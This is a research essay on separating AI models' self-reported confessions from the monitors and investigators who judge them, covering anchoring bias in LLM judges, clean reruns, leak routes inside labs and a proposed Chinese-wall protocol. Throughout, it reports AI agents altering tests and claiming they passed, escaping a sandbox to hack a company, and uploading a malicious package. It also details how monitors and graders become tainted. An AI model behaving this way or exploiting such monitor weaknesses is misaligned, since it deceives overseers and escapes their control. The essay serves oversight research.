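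The results are more reassuring for code reviews, where the average change was only −0.05, compared with about −0.3 for each of the other kinds of text. A model may rely less on someone else's opinion of code because it can check claims against the code itself, but this is a guess based on only five code reviews. The difficult question about an altered test is also why the agent altered it, and running the code can't settle that.

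Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested a classification task from industry, for which people had supplied the correct answers. Showing the model a wrong previous label made it abandon 10.2% of its correct judgements in favour of that label, and prevented 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made. A wrong label resembles a false confession more closely than a low score does. A separate analysis of how the models chose their scores found that the presence of a previous failing score mattered much more than how low it was, most clearly for GPT-4.1. If confessions work the same way, a heavily redacted one might bias judgement nearly as much as the full text.

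Having the model reason step by step did not reduce the overall effect. Telling it to ignore the extra information didn't either, although this did improve accuracy somewhat in the industry task.

A warning worked better in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), where models checked whether documents were up to date and an incomplete record led them to miss problems. Once they were told that the record was incomplete, or had a lower standing than they had assumed, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the problems again, and Claude recovered seven of the eight it had lost. The false alarms that the record had suppressed also came back. The models had apparently stopped relying on the record and gone back to the documents, instead of weighing one against the other. This would be a good result for an investigation meant to reach a verdict from the log alone. But the experiment used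 only 24 pairs, and the one open-weight model responded least to the changes.

Earlier material can push a model towards a contrasting judgement as well as a similar one. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts and the recorded outcomes of past cases separately and found that they pushed a model's new decision in opposite directions. The facts worked by contrast, so a case looked weaker beside a strong one. A monitor that has just read a confession to something outrageous might therefore be more lenient about a small edit. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Temkit in which the positive or negative slant of earlier conversation turns shifted 12 models' later judgements, most of all on items they were uncertain about.

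None of these three experiments used a confession. In the closest test, Barak and colleagues showed confessions to a monitor to see whether this made it more accurate. Investigators also need to know whether the monitor would have reached the same verdict without the confession.

### The clean rerun

A person who has read a confession can't unread it. The lab can find a second person who hasn't read it, but the two may differ in skill, mood or strictness, so any disagreement between them is hard to interpret. If the reader is a model, the lab can give the same log without the confession to a new copy that has the same weights and instructions but no memory of what the first copy read.

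A clean rerun means running the monitor again on the same log with the confession removed. This provides a verdict that the investigation can cite, and comparing it with the first verdict shows how much the confession influenced the monitor.

Running the monitor once is not enough, because a language model's output is partly random and its verdict can vary on identical input. In an invented example, a lab runs its monitor on the shipping log 100 times with the confession and 100 times without it. The monitor flags deliberate cheating 92 times with the confession and 61 times without it, a difference of 31 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 20 to 42 points, so the confession clearly affected the monitor.

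If the lab had done each run only once, it would probably have missed this. There is about a 56% chance (0.92 × 0.61) that both runs would have flagged the edit, and the lab would then have concluded that the confession made no difference. Single runs can also suggest an effect where there is none. If a monitor flags an edit 80% of the time with or without the confession, two single runs will disagree in 32% of cases.

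The lab can use only the unexposed monitor's result, 61 flags in 100 runs, which is much weaker than the 92 from the monitor that read the confession. The confidence interval for the 61 runs from about 51 to 71, so the result only slightly favours cheating. The lab should decide before the rerun what counts as a flag overall, for instance at least half of 100 runs. Otherwise someone who knows about the confession may be tempted to choose a cut-off that produces the expected answer.

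Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, would make repeated runs more alike but not less biased. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that the average effect was about the same at a temperature of zero as at the highest temperature they tried.

Their middle condition suggests adding a third set of 100 runs, in which a bland message, such as a note that the job has finished, replaces the confession. Removing a confession also shortens the log and changes how it ends, either of which might affect a model. If the verdicts match those from the runs with the confession removed, the confession's content caused the difference between the first two sets.

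A hundred runs also measure precisely how one monitor judges one log, but they are not independent evidence. If the monitor is wrong about how shipping charges work, it will repeat the error in every run. For the same reason, Kapetanovic and colleagues based their margins of error on the 20 texts rather than the 185,271 valid scores they collected. To find out whether confessions sway its monitor in general, a lab would need to repeat the exercise on many different logs.

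The rerun works only if the input contains no trace of the confession. An agent may have quoted its report in a later message, or changed how it worked after making the report. The text of the confession can spread through a lab's systems in several ways, one of which invalidates the rerun even if the log has been fully cleaned.

### A monitor trained on confessions

Deleting a confession from the log doesn't remove what a monitor learned from it in training. Labs often fine-tune monitors to improve them, and confessions seem ideal as training data because each one explains what went wrong.

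The risk is that the monitor was trained on the confession itself. It might then recognise the shipping job from its training and flag it for that reason. All 100 clean reruns would agree, but the confession would have tainted every result.

Even if the lab leaves this confession out, a monitor trained on earlier confessions can repeat their errors. For example, agents might often confess falsely after properly correcting a mistaken test, because the instruction to leave the tests alone confuses them. A monitor trained to treat those confessions as correct labels would learn that such corrections are cheating. It could then flag one from the log alone, because it has learned to predict what a model would confess to rather than what the model did.

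To avoid this, the lab could keep a copy of the monitor from before the training, or train a separate one on cases that people had labelled without reading any confessions. It would also need to record which data went into each version, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a rerun was clean.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Independence matters because of how evidence adds up. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the agent cheated, divided by the probability of seeing it if the agent was honest. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless. Updating a belief means multiplying the odds that the agent cheated by this ratio.

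Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent changed a test's expected figure in each of 1,000 jobs. It was cheating in 200 of them and correcting a mistake in 800, so the odds of cheating are 1 to 4. The lab asks for a confession after every job. Agents confess in 80% of the cheating cases and 10% of the honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 8. This produces 160 true confessions and 80 false ones, so after a confession the odds of cheating are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

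Now a monitor reads the logs without the confessions. It flags 75% of the cheating and 15% of the honest corrections, a likelihood ratio of 5. If a job has both a confession and a flag, the lab would like to multiply:

odds after both = odds before × ratio for the confession × ratio for the flag

This gives 1/4 × 8 × 5, which is odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. The calculation is valid only if the confession and the flag are independent *given the truth*. They needn't be unrelated, and they won't be, because both are more common when an agent has cheated. What matters is that, once we know whether the agent cheated, learning that it confessed tells us nothing further about whether the monitor will flag the job. Otherwise the second ratio has to be worked out from jobs with a confession:

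P(flag | cheated and confessed) ÷ P(flag | honest and confessed)

Suppose that the monitor does read the confessions, and usually goes along with them. It flags 95% of the true ones and 85% of the false ones. The ratio for its flag is now 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.1, so its agreement is almost worthless. Here is what happens to the 240 jobs with a confession:

| | Unexposed monitor | Exposed monitor |
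|---|---|---|
| True confessions flagged (of 160) | 120 | 152 |
| False confessions flagged (of 80) | 12 | 68 |
| Share of flagged confessions that are true | 91% | 69% |

The exposed monitor supports 68 of the 80 false confessions, though its higher total of 220 supported confessions, instead of 132, makes it seem to be doing better. If the lab keeps using the ratio of 5 that it measured on logs without confessions, it will put the probability that each supported confession is true at 91%, when it is actually 69%. An honest agent that confessed by mistake would then face a confession and a monitor's finding that appear to be separate pieces of evidence, as the innocent man in Hasel and Kassin's line-up faced two.

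The exposed monitor is still informative when it disagrees. It leaves only 20 of the 240 jobs unflagged, but the agent was honest in 12 of those. A confession is also relevant evidence, so a monitor that weighed it sensibly alongside the log could reach a more accurate conclusion than it would from the log alone. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can help human raters whose own judgements are erratic. But the lab can't then count the confession as additional evidence, because the monitor's conclusion already reflects it.

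Even a monitor that hasn't seen the confession may not be independent. OpenAI attributed most of the errors in its models' confessions to confusion, and an ambiguous instruction that confuses the agent may also confuse the monitor, particularly if both are versions of the same model. If the unexposed monitor flagged 40% of the false confessions instead of 15% because those cases are confusing, it would support 32 of them, and the probability that a flagged confession is true would fall from 91% to 79%.

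A lab can check for this if it has a set of jobs where it knows the truth, such as jobs where its engineers planted the mistakes in the tests. It splits the honest corrections into those that led to a false confession and those that didn't, then compares how often the unexposed monitor flags each group. If the rates are similar, and are also similar when the lab makes the same comparison for jobs where the agent cheated, it can multiply the two ratios. Otherwise, it has to use the lower ratio from the jobs with a confession, or find a monitor that makes different mistakes.

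## How could confession text reach investigators and monitors inside a lab?

A lab can count a monitor's verdict as separate evidence only if the confession reached neither the monitor nor the people who set it up. This is hard to guarantee when the company's systems constantly copy, index and summarise the same text. No lab appears to have published where it keeps confessions or who opens them, so the routes described here are mostly inferred from what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed about their logs, alerts and monitors. The examples that follow the shipping agent's confession are invented.

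### People who do both jobs

The person on call may read a confession before anyone thinks of restricting it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue alerts about its most capable models within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Alerts about likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a lab sent confessions through a channel like this, people in three teams could know about the altered test within an hour.

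OpenAI hasn't said that it does this, but a lab would be tempted to, because a confession can be the first sign of an emergency. A filter team would struggle to screen confessions fast enough for an emergency response. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in one incident in September 2026, a human responder started reviewing an alert three minutes after OpenAI's monitor raised it.

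The engineer who answers the alert may also be the one who best understands the coding tools. If the investigation team asks her a week later what a series of commands in the log was for, she will already know what the agent admitted when she explains them.

Confession text can also reach investigators more slowly, through managers. Suppose a director who supervises both teams reads a weekly note from each, then asks the investigators whether they have looked at the other test files. She has sent them to the second altered file without quoting the confession, and she may not even remember where the idea came from. The Miami filter protocol guarded against this by barring filter lawyers from sharing an immediate supervisor with the investigators. In a lab, both teams would still report to the same people near the top. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that an internal Safety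 Advisory Group may be brought the company's decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient, and that a board committee may oversee those decisions. Such a group would have good reason to ask for both the confession and the findings.

Labs may also be used to sharing sensitive material widely among their own staff, a habit that a filter team would have to work against. The public version of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, omits some passages, but Anthropic made the full text available to an internal team that stress-tests these reports and to its technical employees more broadly.

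### Copies in indexes, tickets and summaries

Restricting access to the original confession leaves copies of it accessible. For example, an investigator who wants to find every job that touched the altered test searches the log store for the file's name. The search system indexed the confession before the filter team locked it, so the first result shows the preview "I changed the expected charge in this file even though". The investigator sees this text without opening anything he was told not to open.

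A dashboard that counts confessions by project could reveal almost as much, and so could a ticket title. If an engineer repairs the grader and titles the ticket "Agent admits editing tests", anyone who looks up the reason for the code change will learn of the confession.

Summaries written by a model are harder to trace because they paraphrase. A nightly summary of coding jobs might mention that an agent "acknowledged tampering with two files", and a search for the confession's exact wording would miss that sentence. An AI assistant that keeps notes from one job to the next could pass on information from the confession days later. It might save a note about the second file while helping the filter team on Monday, then open that file first when the investigators use the assistant on Thursday.

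Before publishing its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic let a copy of its model Mythos 5 read internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review took 24 minutes. Among other criticisms, the model objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident. Such broad access was sensible for finding omissions, but an investigation team's assistant with the same access might come across a confession just as quickly, without anyone asking it to look.

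### Ways into a monitor

Business Today describes OpenAI's monitoring as layered, with probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models that examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents that can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene. An agent that reads the full transcript will also read any confession at the end of it.

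According to Help Net Security, the probes inspect the model's activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. If the lab leaves them running while the agent writes its confession, a probe might react to the internal activity that goes with describing a deception and pass the job to the other layers as suspicious. Cutting the confession out of the log afterwards wouldn't solve this, because the referral would still have resulted from the confession.

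A lab might also expose its monitors to confession text on purpose by asking a model follow-up questions, since some of the replies would amount to confessions. In its research on monitoring models' reasoning, OpenAI found that asking follow-up questions and monitoring the reasoning behind the replies can make a model's behaviour easier to predict.

Engineers can also use what they learn from a confession when they write a monitor's instructions, which may include examples of misbehaviour or a list of things to watch for. For example, an engineer reads the shipping agent's report and adds a line about tests whose expected figure has changed to match a faulty output. The monitor then flags both altered files because of a pattern the engineer learned from the confession, even though its prompt quotes nothing from it.

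OpenAI and Anthropic both say they learn from incidents in roughly this way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company turned failures observed in a long-running model into new evaluations, and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in real use. ConductAtlas, a database of companies' policy terms, reproduces a passage from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy about regularly updating classifiers with monitoring data and lessons from incident response. The practice is worth keeping, but unless someone records where each new example came from, the lab can't later show that a monitor's verdict was independent of a particular confession.

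A confession can change a monitor's verdict through the alert threshold alone, even if nothing from the confession appears in the monitor's prompt or weights. Suppose a monitor scores each job for suspicion from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 80. The shipping job scored 74. The engineers read the confession, decide that the monitor missed a real case, and lower the threshold to 70. A clean rerun on the log gives 74 again, but the monitor now flags the job.

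OpenAI's test of its expanded monitoring has a milder version of this weakness. In July 2026, its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through the expanded system. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when its engineers could already know what to look for, so the replay is weaker evidence about incidents that nobody has studied yet.

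Training a monitor on confessions taints its weights, and this can happen earlier than a lab realises. Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models early in Mythos Preview's training, and Redwood Research says that OpenAI sometimes trains models on previous models' outputs. If such transcripts contained confessions, the new model would have learned from them before anyone made it into a monitor. The lab could then truthfully say that it had never fine-tuned the monitor on a confession, even though the monitor was tainted. Filtering confessions out of the training data would help only if the filter worked. According to The Next Web, one of Mythos 5's criticisms of the August risk report was that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into training.

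Anthropic keeps a partial barrier between monitoring and training. It doesn't train models directly against its monitors. When a monitor or an audit reveals a problem, staff build a simple, fixed evaluation that recreates it, test repairs on that evaluation, and take the training data for the repair from a third source. This stops a model from just learning to satisfy the monitor. But a repair prompted by a confession would still be derivative use of that confession, and Anthropic accepts that its monitors' findings inform training indirectly.

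### Timing, order and blanks

Investigators can infer a lot without seeing any confession text. Suppose a lab normally reviews coding jobs in the first week of each month. If a manager opens an inquiry into one model on the 19th, and no alert explains it, the investigators will guess that someone has information about that model.

The order of the evidence can be just as revealing. If the filter team releases logs from 1,000 coding jobs in random order, the shipping job has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. If it does come first, an investigator who suspects that the team put the important material on top would know to start with that job.

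A visible redaction is the plainest signal that the model confessed, if the lab redacts only the reports that admit something. Anthropic provided a public example when it published Mythos 5's review alongside its risk report. Readers learned that Anthropic had removed an incident and that the model considered it among the most informative about alignment. A label such as "confession withheld" might also influence a monitor, as the mere presence of a failing score did in experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues.

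### A report stored apart, or a call inside the log

OpenAI's method is to ask the model for a confession after it has answered, so a lab can end the investigators' log just before the request and store the rest elsewhere. The request doesn't depend on whether the model misbehaved. If the lab asks for a report after every job and withholds all of them, investigators can't tell from a missing report whether the model confessed.

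This works less well if the agent continues in the same conversation. After confessing to changing two files, it might restore the second one. The log would then contain an unexplained repair that would lead a reader straight to that file.

The reporting tool of Lee and colleagues is much harder to separate, because the position of a report identifies the act. Their test runs had a median length of between 39 and 51 tool calls. If the shipping job had 45 numbered calls and the filter team removed number 23, investigators would see call 22 followed by call 24 and would look at what happened in call 22. The trained agents almost never used the tool during honest work, so the missing number would also be strong evidence that the agent had misbehaved.

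Renumbering the calls hides that gap but leaves other signs of the missing call. The tool may have sent back a reply, the timestamps may jump, and the agent may have written in its reasoning that it was about to report itself. If the filter team also cuts the reasoning, it may remove the only explanation of the edit, much as the Blackwater prosecutors cut testimony that had nothing to do with the protected statements. The filter team also can't remove the report's effect on the agent, which had the report in its context after the call and might otherwise have acted differently. A monitor reading the redacted log would judge those later actions without seeing the report that may have influenced them.

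A lab might still prefer the tool because it gives a warning at once and needs no extra request to the model. A live monitor that reads the agent's tool calls will see the report as the agent makes it. The lab could send reports to a separate destination from the start, but then the monitor would not get the warning.

Neither design deals with admissions that nobody requested. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test in which GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning. The model used it several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times. That remark fits the definition of a confession, but it appears in the middle of the reasoning text. Removing every such remark would make the log much weaker evidence. OpenAI counts a model whose reasoning states its intention to cheat as more monitorable than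 one whose reasoning omits it.

Some training encourages models to admit misbehaviour during ordinary work. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added exercises that start after the misbehaviour has happened and train the model to admit what went wrong and avoid making it worse. A lab would have to decide whether its promise covers these admissions or only the reports it asks for. If it covers only the reports, investigators could legitimately find "I knew the original figure was right" in the agent's reasoning, and walling off the formal confession would protect very little.

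### Graders that saw the reasoning

The best evidence on whether labs can keep text from a particular reader comes from accidents that exposed models' reasoning to training graders. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to the code that assigns rewards, in some cases including models that score answers, in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected tasks using a computer's graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics exercises. It had also affected the training of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was unsure how much the error had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

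Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other exposures. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training against the CoT. With Opus 4.6, a different technical error affected less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding the Opus 4.6 error.

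Redwood acknowledges that its explanation for the repeated failures is speculative. Many groups probably build training exercises in parallel, each can make the same mistake, and nobody is responsible for checking them all. Confessions would be vulnerable in the same way. If one group passed whole transcripts, including confessions, to its grader, the lab could unknowingly break its promise about rewards in all of that group's exercises.

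Redwood thinks reading 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger error, as long as the reader knew what to look for. If 8% of the inputs contain reasoning, the chance that 100 random samples include none is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. If 0.01% do, the chance of finding even one is about 1%. A spot check would therefore catch a leak that affected a whole class of jobs but almost certainly miss one that affected a handful.

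Redwood also suggests a test that resembles a clean rerun. The lab changes only the reasoning text in a transcript and checks whether the reward changes. It could do the same with confessions on thousands of random jobs, without anyone having to read them.

The same article praised OpenAI for seeming to have avoided the problem. OpenAI later disclosed that it hadn't. It had built a system to detect this kind of training automatically, scanned its past runs, and found that some graders had seen reasoning there too. Redwood Research reports that for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was involved in 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task). OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the grader's rewards. It also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and the retrained model scored the same on how easily monitors could follow it. This matters for a filter team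 because the separation looked sound to informed outsiders until OpenAI searched its own records.

Redwood adds, in fairness to Anthropic, that the company didn't rely much on reasoning text in its safety arguments, so keeping that text from graders wasn't a top priority. A lab might take more care over a promise it had made to its models, or it might take less because the models can't check whether the promise was kept.

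OpenAI has since put the rule about graders into general guidance. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that labs should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Under these guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, and labs should store transcripts in a tamper-proof form, such as write-once storage. OpenAI calls these early guidelines, so they are better evidence of what it thinks labs should do than of what it has achieved.

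Write-once storage would help a lab prove that nobody had altered a log after the confession. It would also preserve the call to the reporting tool in that log. The filter team would have to keep the original, give investigators an edited copy, and find a way to show that it had removed only the confession.

### A flag that also switched off the records

In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Its August 2026 risk report disclosed that, until April 2026, those classifiers didn't run on the platforms outside contractors used to give feedback on its models. The Next Web, which quotes the report, says roughly 50,000 people had access and around 133 million exchanges took place.

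The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened. It ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent in that period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate attempts to test the models' safeguards. Staff read the 62 and 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

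Nothing passed between teams here, so this isn't the kind of leak a filter team exists to prevent. But a lab that built a store for confessions would probably include a similar exemption so that its engineers could test and repair the system. If that exemption also stopped the store from recording who had opened a file, the lab couldn't prove that an investigator hadn't read it. The investigator's sincere assurance wouldn't be enough under the standard courts apply to immunized testimony.

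Anthropic published its previous risk report in February, while the gap was still open, and hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It now thinks it is more likely to have similar problems that it doesn't know about.

### Who read the logs in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI relied partly on outsiders. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, documented the incident alongside Redwood Research. METR proposes to investigate such incidents by examining transcripts, interviewing employees, and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. If the lab were withholding a confession, the interviews would be a weak point, as Robert McFarlane's testimony was in the North trial.

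Models have also processed incident logs. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face records through its monitoring models, though it did this to test the system, not to establish what had happened.

Anthropic used a model more directly when assessing its own incidents. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. The model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic compared these statements with clear evidence in the environment that the model was on the real internet, and concluded that its actions were consistent with knowing this. The investigators then edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real and ran Mythos 5 again, and it still took offensive actions.

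The researchers did not try to keep the model's account apart from the other evidence, and seemingly had no reason to, because they were testing whether the account was true. But Anthropic also published the transcript so that others could analyse it. If a lab published a confession, it could never undo that exposure. Later models might learn the text from public training data, and some of those models might be used as monitors.

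Labs do control what outsiders take away. In a separate pilot in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site, gave them devices that "never left the premises", and had the right to redact sensitive information from their public summary. These terms protect the company's secrets, but they can't stop a researcher from remembering something in a later investigation. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* acknowledges using some non-public information that Anthropic had shared for a previous review. That information helped the review, but an evaluator who had read a confession during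 one assignment would carry it into the next in the same way.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, whose access includes monitoring systems, flagged behaviours and records of interventions in training. Those records could reveal a confession indirectly, for example by showing that engineers added a check for edited test files the day after the shipping job.

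Apollo has also accepted a restriction similar to the legal rule on independent sources. It can't publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The restriction applies only to publication, so Apollo's staff may still follow up on what employees tell them.

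## What would a working separation look like, step by step?

Law or computer security already offers a remedy for most of the ways a confession can leak inside a lab, but nobody appears to have combined those remedies for this purpose, so the protocol below is a proposal. It takes its order of events from the privilege and immunity cases and its technical controls from research on computer systems and AI agents.

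A protocol can enforce only a definite promise. Suppose the lab has promised not to use a confession, or anything found through it, to lower the model's reward for the job, restrict its access or withdraw it from service. The lab remains free to repair its graders, tests and other software. It then follows seven steps:

1. When a confession arrives, the lab's software freezes and time-stamps the job's log, any existing alerts, and the settings of every monitor.
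2. The software sends the confession to a custodian and keeps no other copy.
3. The lab names a filter team, which works for the custodian, and an investigation team.
4. The custodian keeps an exposure register, which lists every person and model that has had contact with the confession.
5. An investigation starts only from a trigger that does not depend on the confession.
6. The investigators sign and date their findings before anyone compares them with the confession.
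7. A third party rules on any release that the two teams dispute.

The software should carry out the first two steps after every job, so that a freeze doesn't reveal an admission.

### When an alert came first

Suppose the lab runs an automatic check for changes to test files. The agent finishes the shipping job on Monday at 14:02, and a minute later the check raises an alert that names the first altered file. At 14:05 the lab's software prompts the agent for a confession, which it gives at 14:06.

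The software freezes the log as it stood just before the request, together with the alert and each monitor's version, instructions and alert threshold. For each file, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if the contents change, and sends it to someone outside the lab. The frozen record serves the same purpose as the dated memorandum that the U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to write before a witness testifies. It also lets the lab run Monday's version of a monitor on the log a month later and know that this confession can't have influenced the result.

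The confession goes to a store that the coding system can write to but not read. An engineer on the filter team reads it and enters her name in the register. The investigators come from a standing list, because members of a team appointed for the occasion would know that something had happened.

The alert then stays in the normal queue, and nobody on the filter team moves it up. If the lab normally takes three days to reach such alerts, the investigators open this one on Thursday. They follow a written plan that applies to every alert about test files, and its first task is to list all the test files the job changed. They find the second file from that list, without using the confession.

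The investigators conclude that the agent replaced a correct figure in each file and then reported that every test passed. They can't tell whether it knew the original figures were right, because the log contains no reasoning about that. They sign this finding and send it to the director who decides what happens to the model.

The filter team compares the finding with the confession only at this point. The lab learns from the comparison how accurate the confession was and what the investigators missed, but the director should not see it until she has made her decision. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Use of Immunized Testimony by Sentencing Court* similarly advises prosecutors to keep the substance of compelled testimony from the judge who will sentence the witness, unless the witness has no objection.

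A dispute could arise if the agent kept working after it confessed. The investigators might ask for the rest of the log to see whether the altered tests are still in use, and the filter team might refuse because the agent's later work refers to its confession. The third party, who could be an outside auditor, would hear from the investigators and from someone the lab appointed to argue for the promise. A sensible ruling would release the current versions of the two test files, which answer the investigators' question, and withhold the rest of the log.

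In this version of the case, the lab may lower the reward for the job, stop the agent from editing tests, or withdraw the agent, if the signed finding justifies it. The lab can't treat the tampering as deliberate, or apply any harsher rules it has for deliberate tampering, even though the filter engineer has read "I knew the original figure was right".

### When nobody had noticed

Now suppose the check didn't cover the programming language of the shipping code. The confession arrives at the same time, but no alert comes before it.

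The freeze records an empty list of alerts, which is useful evidence against any later claim that the lab was already suspicious on Monday. The custodian stores the confession, and the filter engineer reads it and enters her name in the register as before. The investigators are told nothing, and no investigation starts.

There is no finding to sign, but the filter team can still check the confession against the log. The lab may use the result only for research and repairs.

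Repairing the code could reveal the confession to investigators. The shipping function still returns 12.05 instead of 12.50, so somebody has to correct it and restore both tests. The engineer who does this learns what the agent confessed and is added to the register. An investigator could also find the correction in the code's history. The lab might hide the correction in a larger batch of maintenance, or accept that it has spoiled any later investigation of this job. A company that is losing money on every parcel should probably accept the spoiled investigation.

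Here the team that owns the shipping code might want to read the whole confession in case the agent damaged anything else, while the filter team offers only the names of the two files. The third party could reasonably settle the dispute by letting one member of the shipping team read the full text, because that team has no say in what happens to the model.

The lab may also extend its check to the missing language from the following Monday. If the agent alters a test after that, that is a new act, and a well-drafted promise would allow the lab to act on it. But the lab would have to be careful about running the extended check on old logs, because the check would find the shipping job, and perhaps earlier tampering, only because of the confession. The lab could use those results to repair code, but not to penalise, restrict or withdraw the model.

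An investigation could still start another way. An accountant might notice that income from shipping had fallen. The lab might already have had a dated plan to extend the check that month. That would help under the test Williams set in the Blackwater appeal, because the lab would have found the evidence anyway. Or the lab might audit a random sample of coding jobs. If the sample included the shipping job, the case could continue as it did after the alert.

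If random audits are the only other way to find misbehaviour, and they cover 2% of jobs, the lab will be unable to act against the model in about 98 of every 100 cases that it knows about only from a confession. Auditing 10% of jobs would reduce this to about 90, as long as the lab chose the rate in advance. That is a lot to give up for a promise that covers derivative use. A lab unwilling to accept this should tell the model plainly that it may follow leads from a confession.

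### Access that depends on what someone has read

An ordinary access list shows which files a person may open. The protocol also needs a rule that depends on which files the person has already opened. Financial firms faced the same problem, and in 1989 Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* gave a mathematical model of how these firms separate clients with conflicting interests.

Their example is an analyst who may advise an oil company and a bank, but not two competing oil companies. The model groups each company's files into a dataset, and the datasets of competitors into a conflict class. A new analyst may open any dataset. Once she has opened Oil Company A's files, the computer blocks her from opening Oil Company B's, but she can still open the bank's. To apply this rule, the computer records who has opened what in a table with a row for every user and a column for every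 file.

In a lab, the confession and the investigation file for the shipping job would form one conflict class, so an engineer could open either but not both. The access history in the table is especially useful when plans change. Brewer and Nash describe a manager who suddenly needs one analyst to cover for a sick colleague. The table shows whether that analyst has already read a competitor's files, which a list of permissions doesn't show.

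The lab has no reason to keep the confession from investigators permanently. They could read it once they have signed their finding and the director has made her decision, but they could not then join a later investigation of the same conduct.

Brewer and Nash also restrict writing, because information can leak through a place that both sides use. Suppose a filter engineer who can read the confession also posts to the lab's ticket system, which the investigators use. She could pass on the confession in a ticket's title. Brewer and Nash's rule bars anyone who can read one company's private files from writing to another company's, so lab software that applied the rule would stop her from posting there.

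The rule exempts sanitized information, which no longer reveals whose it is. Brewer and Nash warn that sanitizing works only when there is enough data to keep a reader from inferring the source. A lab could safely tell everyone that 31 of last month's 4,000 coding jobs produced confessions about altered tests, but it couldn't sanitize a report about the only shipping job.

A computer can record only what people open on it. It can't record a conversation at lunch, so the exposure register needs entries made by hand as well as automatic ones. For the shipping job, some entries might look like this:

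| Person or model | Contact with the confession | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Confession grader, one running copy | Read the full text to score it | The lab closes that copy after scoring |
| Filter engineer | Read the full text | She can't investigate this job |
| Repair engineer | Learned which two files to restore | He can't explain the log to investigators |
| Coding director | Heard at lunch that the agent had confessed | Someone else decides about the model |
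| Monitor, version 8 | Trained on the full text | The lab uses version 7 for clean reruns |

The register has to distinguish a running copy of a model, which the lab can replace with a fresh one, from weights trained on the confession. The custodian also has to keep the register from the investigators, since they would learn from an entry that the agent had confessed.

### Labels that follow the text

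File permissions on the confession don't cover an AI assistant's summary of it, because the summary is a new file with its own permissions. Information-flow control deals with this by labelling the original text and applying the same label to everything derived from it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. A label can list the people who may read a piece of data. When an agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose Ana and Ben may read the confession, while Ben and Carla may read the log. Only Ben may read a summary that draws on both. If the agent tries to email the summary to Carla, FIDES checks the recipient against the label and blocks the message.

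Labels can be too broad, because nobody can trace precisely which inputs influenced a language model's answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that a system currently has to treat every input as an influence. If an assistant had read the confession, everything it wrote for the rest of the session would therefore be restricted, including text on unrelated subjects.

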